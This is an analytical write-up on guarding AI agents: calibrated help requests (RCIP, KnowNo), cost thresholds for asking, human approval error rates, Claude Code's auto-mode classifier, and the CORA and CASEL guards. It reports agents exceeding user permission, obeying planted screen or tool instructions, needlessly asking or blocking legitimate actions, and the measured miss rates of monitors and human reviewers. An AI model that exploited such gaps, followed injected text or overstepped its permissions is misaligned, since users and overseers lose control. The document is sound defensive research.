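Lidard and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios and δ = 0.01 in all experiments. In hallway navigation, two simulated cars must choose different hallways from a row of five narrow ones. In social navigation, a simulated robot helps a person collect objects around a house. In the two hardware tasks, robot arms sort household items. The researchers set the limit on missed actions at 15% in the simulations and 25% on hardware, and compared RCIP and KnowNo at the same rate of missed actions.

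| Task | Success without any help | RCIP: success | RCIP: help rate | KnowNo: success | KnowNo: help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway navigation | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Social navigation | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Sorting by category | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Sorting with two arms | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

In the hallway task, RCIP asked for help less than half as often as KnowNo at almost the same success rate. The reductions on hardware were much smaller, at 11 percentage points in one task and 8 in the other, and the robot still asked in more than four out of five episodes. Both sorting tasks used an April 2024 version of GPT-4 with no further training. Better predictors made a large difference in the hallway task, where a second model lowered the help rate from 0.27 to 0.04 with no loss of success, and a third lowered it to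 zero.

The result for social navigation is hard to explain. A robot that always took its most confident action succeeded in 61% of episodes, while RCIP reportedly succeeded in 86% and asked for help in almost none. Changing the cut-off or the temperature can't make the top choice right more often, except where merging intents changes which action ranks first. The help rate of 0.00 may therefore be an error, and the hallway result is the better evidence.

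### When asking is worth its cost

RCIP leaves the budgets to the user. To see what a sensible budget would be, it helps to put a price on each request. Let p be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, c its severity weight, and h the cost of asking once, on the same scale as c. (This h has nothing to do with the function h in the p-value.) Suppose for now that the person always answers correctly. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × c. If it asks, the loss is h. Asking is therefore better when p × c > h, or

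p > h / c

This is a version of a rule that the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that can decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes the rule as abstaining when the expected loss on a case exceeds the penalty for abstaining. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form in which that penalty can vary by case, which would suit an owner who minds interruptions more at night than during office hours.

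With h = 0.02, the office agent should ask about an irreversible payment if the chance of error is above 2%, and about an email if it is above 20%. For a draft, the threshold would be 200%, so the agent should never ask, because even a draft that is certain to be wrong does less harm than the interruption.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which they never are in practice. If the model estimates a 1% chance of a wrong payment when the true chance is 5%, the agent pays without asking, although the expected loss from paying is more than twice the loss from asking. A conformal limit holds even when the model's probabilities are wrong.

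### Every limit implies a price

An owner who sets a limit on harm also determines how much harm the agent will risk to avoid one interruption. Suppose the office agent receives 1,000 requests of six kinds, with known chances of error. Each request it handles alone uses p × c of the harm budget and saves one interruption. To save the most interruptions, it should start with the requests that have the lowest p × c. The table lists the six kinds in that order.

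| Kind of request | Number | Chance of error (p) | Expected harm of each (p × c) | Total harm if the agent handles all rows down to this one | Help requests that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear drafts | 500 | 4% | 0.0004 | 0.2 | 500 |
| Clear emails | 150 | 2% | 0.002 | 0.5 | 350 |
| Doubtful drafts | 200 | 40% | 0.004 | 1.3 | 150 |
| Clear payments | 60 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 1.6 | 90 |
| Doubtful emails | 50 | 30% | 0.03 | 3.1 | 40 |
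| Doubtful payments | 40 | 10% | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.02 for asking, the agent handles the first four kinds alone and asks about the remaining 90 requests. Limiting average harm to 0.0016 or help requests to 9% leads to the same decisions. Franc and colleagues prove a similar general result for classifiers. The designer can set a penalty for abstaining, limit the average loss among accepted answers or limit the share of abstentions. In all three settings, the best strategy compares the expected loss on each case with a single threshold, and only the method for finding the threshold differs.

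The owner can use this to check a budget. Limiting help requests to 4% means the agent also handles the doubtful emails alone, which makes sense only if the harm of an interruption is at least 0.03, nearly a third of the harm of an email sent in error. An owner who thinks interruptions are less harmful than that should allow more requests.

The table also shows a weakness in using one threshold on the chance of error for every kind of action. If the agent acts alone whenever p is at most 10%, it asks for help with 250 requests, all of them doubtful emails and drafts, but makes the doubtful payments on its own, and the total harm is 4.8. The cost-ratio rule reduces the help requests to 90 and the total harm to 1.6. The owner can get this benefit within a conformal method by using p × c as the risk score. The loss is still monotone, so the calibration works as before. The agent then has to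 know the severity before it acts, which is easy if severity depends only on the kind of action.

### Who can supply the price

Franc and colleagues note that the cost of abstaining is hard to state when it comes in different units from the cost of an error. For some office tasks, both can be stated in money. If a wrong irreversible payment costs the firm $5,000 on average and a question takes five minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, asking costs $5, and h is 0.001. At that value, the agent would handle only the clear drafts alone and ask for help with half of all requests. The earlier value of 0.02 amounts to $100 per question. The head of finance could estimate the average cost of a wrong payment, and the people who answer the questions could estimate how long each one takes.

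A limit on help requests may be more natural when the main constraint is how many people can process. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends a limit when the cost of abstaining can't be specified precisely, and credits Chow with deriving the best rule for both a known cost and a limit in 1957. If one employee can review 90 of the 1,000 requests the agent receives each day, the limit is 9%, and the table shows the corresponding price.

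Experts have helped supply such numbers in medicine. Five clinicians contributed to Li and Yu's decision specifications and endorsed the error budgets as reference points. For a patient with melanoma, a serious skin cancer, the penalty is 10 for routine follow-up, 4 for referral to a dermatologist, 1 for a biopsy and 0 for the urgent specialist pathway. Li and Yu define severe errors separately from these penalties, so changing a penalty doesn't change which errors count as severe. For chest X-rays, their method reduced harmful actions on severe cases from 4.68% to 0.54%, but the average penalty rose from 0.391 to 1.181. Always taking the safe action would have resulted in an average penalty of 2.935.

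Lidard and colleagues hope to use people's choices to learn how much autonomy they want. Approval clicks would be poor evidence of this, because a person who repeatedly clicks "allow" may still value being asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

### Needed and unneeded requests

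RCIP's help budget counts every request equally, whether it prevents a mistake or interrupts a person about something the agent would have got right. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) treats these two cases separately, with two requirements for any rule that sends cases to people: few errors should escape review, and reviewers should waste little effort on cases that the system had right.

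The results for RCIP allow a rough estimate of the unneeded requests. When sorting by category, the robot would have failed in 42% of episodes without help but asked in 87%, so in at least 45% of episodes it asked when it would have succeeded alone. With two arms, it did so in at least 25%. In hallway navigation, KnowNo asked needlessly in at least 17% of episodes. RCIP asked for help in 27% of episodes there, and its success rate was also 27 points higher than without help. If both figures are exact, RCIP asked only in episodes that would otherwise have failed.

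A high share of unneeded requests doesn't always mean that an agent asks too much. If a payment has a 3% chance of being wrong, the agent should ask at h = 0.02, even though the payment would have been right in 97 of 100 such cases. At this value of h, 35 of the agent's 50 requests about emails and 36 of its 40 requests about payments are unneeded on average. An owner who judged the agent by its unneeded requests would be tempted to drop the requests about payments first, although those 40 prevent more harm than the 50 about emails.

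The owner can limit unneeded requests separately by defining a loss that equals 1 when the agent asks for help but its own choice would have been right, then using learn-then-test to certify limits on both this loss and the harm. This requires a record of what the agent would have done in every calibration case.

### When the person approves a harmful action

If the person sometimes approves a wrong action, contrary to what KnowNo and RCIP assume, asking no longer brings the harm down to 0. Let v be the chance that the person catches a wrong action, and suppose that they never reject a right one. The expected loss from asking is then h + (1 − v) × p × c, and asking is better only when

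p > h / (c × v)

With h = 0.02 and a person who catches half of the wrong payments, the cut-off for payments rises from 2% to 4%.

Recent measurements put v well below 1. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest, an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, a coding agent that asks for permission before running many commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans that Claude presents. Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects.

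Reviewers were more careful in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but let through about 60% of the unrequested actions. A person approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

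Fatigue alone can't explain these results, since the group with fewer prompts approved more of the unwanted actions. Yan compared whole designs, so the study doesn't isolate the cause. The share of prompts that involve unwanted actions may also matter. Yan's participants saw an unwanted action in more than a third of cases, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones. If an agent made fewer unneeded requests, a higher share of its requests would involve wrong actions, and people might then look more closely.

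The content of the approval prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, such as by showing a command that runs a script but not what the script would do to the files.

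If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of wrong actions, most of the office agent's questions are pointless. At h = 0.02, the cut-off for payments rises to 15%, and the cut-off for emails is above 100%, so the agent would never ask about emails. If the agent keeps asking about the same 90 requests, the expected harm is 6.4, compared with 1.6 with a perfect reviewer and 7.1 with no questions. Neither asking nor acting without asking is then a good way to handle a doubtful payment, so the firm needs another safeguard, such as a second reviewer, a delay during which it can cancel the payment, or an outright block.

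The owner can include the person's errors in the calibration by counting the full severity of every wrong action the person approves. If v is the same at every threshold, the loss remains monotone and conformal risk control still applies. If people pay less attention as prompts become more frequent, a lower threshold can increase the harm, so the loss is no longer monotone. The owner would also need calibration data from runs of the agent at each threshold, because people's answers at one help rate may not predict their answers at another.

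### A deployed classifier without a guarantee

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. For riskier actions, a language model instructed to err towards blocking first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict. If it flags the action, it then reasons about the action at length. When an action is blocked, Claude receives the reason and tries another approach. The system alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

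The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier needlessly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user allowed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

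Choosing the second result over the first implies a relative weight for misses and needless blocks, just as a budget does. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 checked actions is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage avoids about 809 needless blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action. The choice then makes sense only if a miss is no worse than about 780 needless blocks. That may be reasonable here, because a needless block usually leads to one retry by the machine. It would be harder to defend if every block interrupted a person, or if the missed action were an irreversible payment.

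Anthropic later reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment with paid testers. It also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between users could explain part of the gap. Yan cites a separate benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far when instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

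These are measured error rates, with no conformal guarantee for future use. With about nine misses in 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%, even if the cases were a random sample. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. With 52 independent cases and δ = 0.05, learn-then-test could certify a miss rate of at most 10% only if the classifier had missed no more than one of them.

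## A phone agent that limits the harmful actions it executes

*CORA* checks a phone agent's actions before they are executed, as Claude Code's auto mode does for a coding agent, but sets the check's threshold by conformal risk control. The agent works in small steps, such as taps, swipes and typed entries. One wrong tap can send money, give an app access to the user's contacts or disclose a private photo.

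### From a proposed tap to a decision

Every step goes through the same sequence.

1. The base agent, which CORA leaves unchanged, looks at the screen and proposes an action.
2. A trained model called the Guardian gives the action a risk score s from 0 to 1, based on the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the action itself.
3. If s is at or below the threshold τ, the phone carries out the action.
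4. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the problem, names the type of harm and chooses a response. "Confirm" asks the user, "reflect" makes the agent reconsider, and "abort" stops the task.

In demonstrations on the *CORA* project page, the system aborts when a user asks it to let anyone edit a document of passwords, and it asks for confirmation before a one-tap purchase. The Guardian has to score the action as well as the screen because the same screen can show both "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer". Under a rule called Goal-Lock, both models also treat the user's original goal as fixed and any text on the screen as untrusted, so a pop-up with instructions to send a password shouldn't change the goal.

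*SeerGuard* (2026), a later guard for phone agents, also predicts an action's outcome before rating its risk. Conformal risk control could calibrate that kind of score too.

### A loss that counts every harm as 1

Let ℓ be 1 if a proposed action is harmful and 0 if it is safe. The executed-harm loss is

L(τ) = ℓ × 1{s ≤ τ}

CORA applies the conformal risk control rule with a maximum loss of 1, so it picks the largest τ for which

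(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,075 actions and a budget of 5%, the agent may execute at most 52 harmful ones.

The short proof in *CORA* skips a step by treating the new action as interchangeable with the calibration actions at the chosen threshold, even though CORA calculates that threshold without the new action. The full proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues supplies the missing step using the hindsight threshold τ*, so the result holds if the actions are exchangeable. However, steps from the same run usually aren't exchangeable. CORA keeps each run within one data set, which prevents leaks between training, calibration and testing, but steps within the calibration set still depend on each other.

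The loss has no severity weight, so an action that reveals one phone number counts as much as one that empties a bank account. The Guardian's training does count each harmful example three times as much as a safe one. But this weight is the same for all harmful examples, and it changes only the scores. If the Guardian learned its training objective perfectly, the weight would give an action with a 25% chance of harm a score of 0.5. The ranking of actions would stay the same, so calibration would choose a higher threshold and the agent would execute the same actions. A real model may learn different patterns because of the weight.

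The scores are also inflated because about half of the training examples were harmful. If only 5% of real actions were harmful, a perfectly trained Guardian would score an action with a 25% chance of harm at 0.95. Users therefore can't read the scores as probabilities, and a high threshold doesn't mean that the agent takes only actions it should avoid.

CORA could account for severity in its guarantee by using the weight c in place of ℓ for harmful actions, if someone graded the harm in the calibration data.

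### Harm per proposal and harm per executed action

*CORA* tells users that α = 0.01 ensures that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". The theorem promises less. A rejected action has a loss of 0 but still counts as a case in the average, so the budget limits harmful executions as a share of all proposed actions. The quoted sentence describes selective risk, the average loss among only those actions the agent carried out alone. The two are related by a division:

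selective risk = harmful executions per proposal / share of proposals executed

Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 actions and the budget is 1%, which allows 100 harmful executions on average. Those 100 could make up 1% of the executed actions if the agent executes all 10,000 proposals, 5% if it executes 2,000, and 100% if it executes only 100.

The 5% case could arise with a useless Guardian. Suppose 5% of proposals are harmful and the scores are random. Calibration then lets the agent execute about a fifth of its proposals, which keeps harmful executions at 1% of proposals. But 5% of the executed actions are harmful, the same rate as with no Guardian.

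A useful score lowers both figures. With the thresholds from the earlier table, the office agent handles 800 of its 999 requests alone at τ = 0.4 and has a total weighted loss of 8.80, or 0.0088 per request and 0.011 per action it carried out alone. At τ = 0.1 it handles 400 alone, with a loss of 0.0003 per request and 0.00075 per action. If the budget is 0.01, the loss at τ = 0.4 is within it per request but exceeds it per action.

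*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) calls the average over all cases marginal deployment risk and recommends it when there is a fixed overall budget, as when a firm sets aside money for the agent's mistakes. It recommends a selective measure when only low-risk cases should go ahead. An employee deciding whether to double-check completed payments also needs the selective measure.

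Selective guarantees are older than CORA. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) lets users set the error rate among the answers a classifier gives. On a standard image test, the method guaranteed a 2% error rate among answered cases, with 99.9% probability, while answering almost 60% of cases. Those errors would be only about 1.2% of all cases.

Selective risk is harder to limit because both the harm and the number of executed actions change with the threshold. One solution is to rewrite the limit using A, which is 1 if the agent acts alone and 0 otherwise, and L, the loss from the action. Selective risk is at most α exactly when the average of A × (L − α) is at most 0. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) uses this form and also certifies a minimum share of accepted cases, so a system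 can't pass by rejecting almost everything.

For the office agent with α = 0.01, each action the agent carries out alone adds its loss minus 0.01 to the total. The total is 4.70 − 7.00 = −2.30 at τ = 0.3 and 8.80 − 8.00 = 0.80 at τ = 0.4. To allow for chance, the owner can apply the Hoeffding-Bentkus test to only these actions. The p-value at τ = 0.1 is then 0.053, just too high for δ = 0.05, whereas it was about 0.0002 with the limit per request. Certifying τ = 0.2 would take about 1,750 calibration cases with the same proportions of errors.

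### The Phone-Harm benchmark

*CORA* introduces Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 benign phone tasks. The harmful tasks cover 29 apps and fall into three groups of 50:

- In misuse tasks, the user asks for something harmful, most often the theft of private information.
- In injection tasks, text on the screen tries to redirect the agent, usually through an advertising banner or a pop-up.
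- In misbehavior tasks, the user's goal is harmless but the agent makes a dangerous mistake, such as choosing the wrong recipient.

Human annotators labeled each step as harmful or safe without looking at later steps. These labels fit the executed-harm loss, but Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) show in *G-CARB* that the chance of harm per episode can be high even when the rate of harmful steps is low. The benchmark grades the harmful tasks as critical, high or medium risk, with 50 tasks in each grade. CORA reports a single harm rate for all three grades, so readers can't tell whether the remaining harm was mostly severe.

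CORA evaluates new runs by having a language model judge whether each step is harmful. For misuse and misbehavior tasks, the model is instructed to answer "no" when the evidence is insufficient, so the measured harm rates may miss doubtful cases. CORA reports high agreement between this judge and human annotators but gives no figure.

### More actions at a similar rate of harm

The table compares CORA with three unguarded agents. "Harm" is the number of harmful executions as a percentage of all steps.

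| System | Harmful tasks: harm | Harmful tasks: share executed | All tasks: harm | All tasks: share executed | All tasks: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40% | 37.50% | 0.20% | 68.75% | 0.29% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 5.73% | 54.55% | 2.87% | 77.28% | 3.71% |
| AutoGLM | 3.58% | 44.44% | 1.79% | 72.22% | 2.48% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 79.80% | 2.19% | 89.69% | 2.44% |

*CORA* reports a "goal achievement rate", which its appendix defines as the share of steps executed, whether or not the agent completed the task. Some figures for the harmful tasks conflict with the paper's definitions. GPT-5 mini's reported selective risk on those tasks is 0.34%, below its 0.40% harm per step. This is impossible because selective risk is harm per step divided by the share of steps executed, which can't exceed 1. The selective risks for all 300 tasks match this division, so the table includes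 only those.

CORA executed a larger share of actions than AutoGLM, its base agent, with almost the same selective risk but more harm per step. The results therefore support the claim that CORA lets an agent do more at a similar selective risk, but not that it makes the agent less harmful.

Even that comparison is uncertain, because adding a keyword filter to AutoGLM raised its harm on the harmful tasks from 3.58% to 24.37%. A filter that only blocks actions can't add harm if the agent proposes the same actions, so the proposals or the scoring must have differed between runs. AutoGLM's harm was 4.30% both when it checked its own actions and when another model reviewed them, about the same as CORA's 4.37%.

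CORA's harm per step depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the guard. Adding the benign tasks lowered it from 4.37% to 2.19%, although CORA's behavior on the harmful tasks hadn't changed. A 5% budget is therefore little evidence of safety unless harmful proposals are about as common in the calibration data as in real use. CORA's developers deliberately kept Phone-Harm separate from the calibration data, which makes it a useful test on unfamiliar tasks but means the theorem doesn't cover the results.

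### Interruptions and completed tasks

CORA sent 19.23% of steps to the Diagnostician on harmful tasks and 0.42% on benign ones. These aren't all help requests, because two of the Diagnostician's three responses, "reflect" and "abort", don't ask the user anything. The published rates don't separate the three responses, so they can't be compared directly with the help rates of KnowNo or RCIP.

False alarms were much more common on MobileRisk, a benchmark from *OS-Sentinel*, a paper on detecting unsafe behavior in phone agents. CORA caught 76.47% of unsafe cases there but flagged 53.92% of safe ones. A model acting as a critic caught 28.57% of unsafe cases and flagged 9.76% of safe ones. *CORA* emphasizes the method's higher F1 score, 66.38% compared with 19.05% for the critic. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

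However, the published rates imply that about half of the cases in CORA's test were unsafe, compared with only about 5% in the critic's test. F1 depends heavily on this share. If CORA kept the same detection and false-alarm rates on a test with the critic's share of unsafe cases, its F1 would be about 14%, below the critic's score.

On 20 safe tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, AutoGLM completed six without CORA's guard and eight with it. The difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the guard made the agent less capable.

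### What the threshold leaves out

The ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of the system, use 1,075 actions and a single budget of 5%. The table below gives the published percentages as counts. Its last two columns come from a separate experiment on the Diagnostician that used the same thresholds.

| Threshold τ | Executed | Harmful among them | Diagnostician experiment: executed | Diagnostician experiment: harmful |
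|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 922 | 6 | 974 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 957 | 20 | 996 | 56 |
| 0.952 (chosen by calibration) | 967 | 26 | 1,003 | 61 |

At the calibrated threshold in the first experiment, harmful executed actions made up 2.42% of proposals, or 2.69% of executed actions. *CORA* presents this threshold as the best of those tested because it sends the fewest actions to the Diagnostician while staying within budget. But raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.952 added ten executed actions, six of them harmful. Few users would accept six harmful actions to avoid ten checks. The calibration rule permits them because it always selects the highest threshold within the budget.

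The Diagnostician experiment had 61 harmful executions at the same threshold, or 5.67%, which is over budget. This is probably because the counts include rejected actions that the Diagnostician then allowed. If so, it let through 36 more actions at τ = 0.952, and 35 of them were harmful. Replacing the Diagnostician with simple rules raised harm to 8.84%.

The guarantee covers only actions that the Guardian's score allows. To cover the whole system, the loss would also have to include harmful actions that the Diagnostician lets through, just as the office agent's owner can include those that a person approves. The loss would then no longer be 0 when the Guardian rejects everything, so there may be no threshold that meets a small budget. In this experiment, a 5% budget would have required a threshold of about 0.8.

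CORA also leaves unclear which data determined the threshold, because it describes the 1,075 actions both as a calibration pool and as a holdout set. If the rule had used these actions, it would have allowed 52 harmful executions, twice the 26 in the first experiment. A threshold chosen on other data could explain the gap. CORA reports results for only one budget, so readers can't check whether the measured harm follows the budget as a user changes it.

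At τ = 0.7, Goal-Lock reduced harm from 5.58% to 1.30%. Scoring the proposed action as well as the screen made less difference after calibration. The agent executed 89.95% of actions with 2.42% harm when both were scored, and 90.23% with 2.70% harm when only the screen was scored.

### Adjusting for a different mix of apps

A phone user may open banking apps more often than the calibration data assumed. *CORA* proposes giving each calibration action a weight w, equal to its app's share of current use divided by that app's share of the calibration data. The system estimates current use from unlabeled actions and caps extreme weights. It then picks the largest τ for which

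(w₁L₁(τ) + … + wₙLₙ(τ) + w_max) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max) ≤ α

where w_max is the largest weight allowed.

For the office agent, the kind of request can replace the app. Suppose 70% of calibration requests were for drafts, 20% for emails and 10% for payments, and the mix changes to 50%, 20% and 30%. The weights are then about 0.71, 1 and 3. At τ = 0.4, the left side of the rule rises from 0.0098 to 0.024, more than twice the budget of 0.01. It is still 0.014 at τ = 0.3 but falls to 0.007 at τ = 0.2, so the owner has to lower the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2. The smallest usable budget also triples, from 0.001 to about 0.003.

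Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a guarantee for a similar rule that uses the new case's own weight instead of the largest one. Their proof requires correct weights and assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If the weights depend only on the app, the distribution of goals, screens, proposed actions and harms within each app must stay the same. A redesigned payment screen or a new version of the base agent could break this assumption.

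CORA doesn't claim that its weighted rule keeps the exact guarantee, and reports no test of it on a changed mix of apps. Capping the weights can also give too little influence to apps whose use has grown sharply. If an app never appeared in the calibration data, it has no cases to weight, so the owner has to collect and label some before the calibration can account for it.

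## Weighting tool calls by severity and reversibility

CORA counts every harmful action as 1. Zhang and colleagues' Consequence-Aware Selective Execution Layer (CASEL) gives more weight to actions that would do more damage. It checks each of an agent's tool calls, such as a search or a payment, before the call runs. For each call, it estimates the probability p that the call is wrong and the consequence c if it is, which serves as the severity weight. The product p × c is the expected harm of running the call unchecked.

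Agents might not adjust for severity and reversibility on their own. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models with planted instructions from people who had no authority to give them. The agents followed 45.9% of the instructions to make a reversible change and 44.8% of those to move money or send out credentials.

### Where the consequence number comes from

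CASEL estimates the consequence as

c = clip(c_base × M_scope, 0, 1)

Here c_base is a fixed severity for each tool, which the operator sets from facts such as whether the tool can change data, transfer money or read sensitive information. M_scope adjusts it for each call, according to the number of records, the amount of money or the cost of rolling the action back. "Clip" means any result above 1 becomes 1.

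Suppose the office agent's payment tool has a base severity of 0.5. A scope factor of 0.2 for a $50 invoice gives a consequence of 0.1, and a factor of 1.8 for a $20,000 invoice gives 0.9. The consequence is capped at 1, so any factor of 2 or more gives the same value, even if one loss is very large and another is ruinous.

The operator needs the scope factor because one tool can do both trivial and serious things. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which sorts tool calls into four risk tiers, gives the example of a bulk deletion with and without a filter. The wording of a call can also mislead. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn that a database command beginning with SELECT looks like a read but can call functions that have other effects.

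Zhang and colleagues give no severities for real tools. In their tests, they draw consequence values at random, mostly from 0.02 to 0.20 for reads, 0.15 to 0.70 for reversible changes and 0.55 to 1 for irreversible actions.

### Why reversibility stays out of the number

CASEL also assigns each call to one of four classes: read-only, reversible, compensable or irreversible. Nobody can exactly undo a compensable action, but a later action can make up for it, as a refund does for a charge. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces classes like these to the saga pattern in databases, which pairs the steps of a long transaction with steps that compensate for them.

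The class determines which safeguards CASEL can use. CASEL can always run a call directly, verify it first, ask the user a clarifying question or abstain. It can use a sandbox, where the call runs without lasting effect, only if the change is reversible or the tool offers a dry run. It can ask a person for approval only if the action is compensable or irreversible.

Severity and reversibility are separate properties of an action. A reversible change to access rights can expose confidential files before anyone reverses it, while a thank-you email is harmless even though it can't be unsent. Multiplying the two properties into one number would hide which safeguard the action needs. Zhang and colleagues don't separate them completely, because their scope factor includes the cost of rolling back an action.

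*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores tool calls by how reversible they are. An expert lists the actions that can undo each tool call and rates them: 1 for a perfect inverse, less for compensation that leaves some loss, and 0 if the effect is irreversible. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the sequence if that score is below 0.80. The score doesn't account for how likely an action is to be wrong or how much harm it would do.

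In simulated retail tasks, POLAR blocked 150 attempts by one model to return delivered orders, although a return may be what the customer wants. It improved the average task reward in only eight of 18 combinations of model and domain. In airline tasks, a version that blocked almost every change raised the reward by 0.087, about as much as the full system's 0.080. Changing the experts' loss weights moved the reward by at most 0.053, but task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so this is weak evidence of whether the weights were right.

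### Three calls with the same chance of error

For each available safeguard m, CASEL computes

J(m) = γ × p × c + λ × k + μ × q

and picks the safeguard with the lowest total. Here γ is the share of errors that remain after the safeguard, k is its computing cost and q is its burden on the user. The operator chooses λ and μ to put these costs on the same scale as harm. This extends the cost-ratio rule for help requests to several safeguards.

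The table applies the formula to three calls that each have a 20% chance of being wrong, with λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015. The last three columns give J(m), with a dash where the safeguard is unavailable.

| Safeguard | γ | k | q | Search, c = 0.05 | Reversible edit, c = 0.4 | Irreversible payment, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run directly | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | **0.0100** | 0.0800 | 0.1800 |
| Verify | 0.42 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.0242 | 0.0536 | 0.0956 |
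| Sandbox | 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.04 | – | **0.0446** | – |
| Approval | 0.04 | 2.2 | 0.65 | – | – | **0.0610** |

For the payment, the cost of approval is 0.04 × 0.18 + 0.02 × 2.2 + 0.015 × 0.65 = 0.0610. The search therefore runs directly, the edit goes to a sandbox and the payment goes to a person for approval. Zhang and colleagues list only three values of q for the four safeguards, and the q of 0 for verification in the table is an assumption. A q of 0.04 would add 0.0006 to the cost of verification and would not change any of the choices.

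The payment shows the effect of the reversibility class. If CASEL could use a sandbox for it, the cost would be 0.0596, slightly less than the cost of approval, so the formula alone would pick the sandbox, which can't work for an irreversible payment.

Approval wins only because Zhang and colleagues assume it stops 96% of errors. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how often people approve unsafe requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They assigned 80 volunteers to four approval screens, and each volunteer judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 24.2% with the best screen, which restated the user's restrictions and described the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps. They approved 32.5% with a plain log of the same facts, and the difference between the log and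 the best screen could be due to chance.

With the ordinary prompt's figure for γ, J(m) is 0.153 for asking a person to approve the payment. With the best screen's figure it is 0.097, still slightly above the 0.096 for verification, so CASEL would verify the payment instead of asking a person. Human approval is the better choice only if reviewers catch at least 77% of errors. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to catch than the study's unsafe requests, two thirds of which looked dangerous only in light of earlier steps. But people using the best screen also rejected 14% of legitimate requests, which J(m) leaves out, and the figure for verification is an assumption.

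### Results in simulation

Zhang and colleagues compared CASEL with simpler rules in a simulation with 20 random seeds. Each seed had 6,000 test runs of 20 actions, or 120,000 actions in total. Of these actions, 58% were reads, 28% were reversible changes and 14% were irreversible. CASEL received noisy estimates of p and c. The simulation used no real agent or tool, and each safeguard removed the share of errors that its γ specified.

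In the table, a severe error is a failed action with a consequence of at least 0.45. All the rules except the first use the same amount of computation.

| Rule | Runs with a severe error | Average total harm per run | Runs without any error | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 32.76% | 0.428 | 29.48% | 0% |
| Safeguards for the highest p | 14.75% | 0.184 | 48.79% | 6.9% |
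| Safeguards for the highest c | 4.38% | 0.136 | 43.54% | 13.8% |
| Safeguards for the highest p × c | 5.82% | 0.120 | 46.26% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 47.01% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.53% | 0.194 | 46.56% | 0% |
| CASEL with a harm budget per run | 11.82% | 0.167 | 45.82% | 4.3% |

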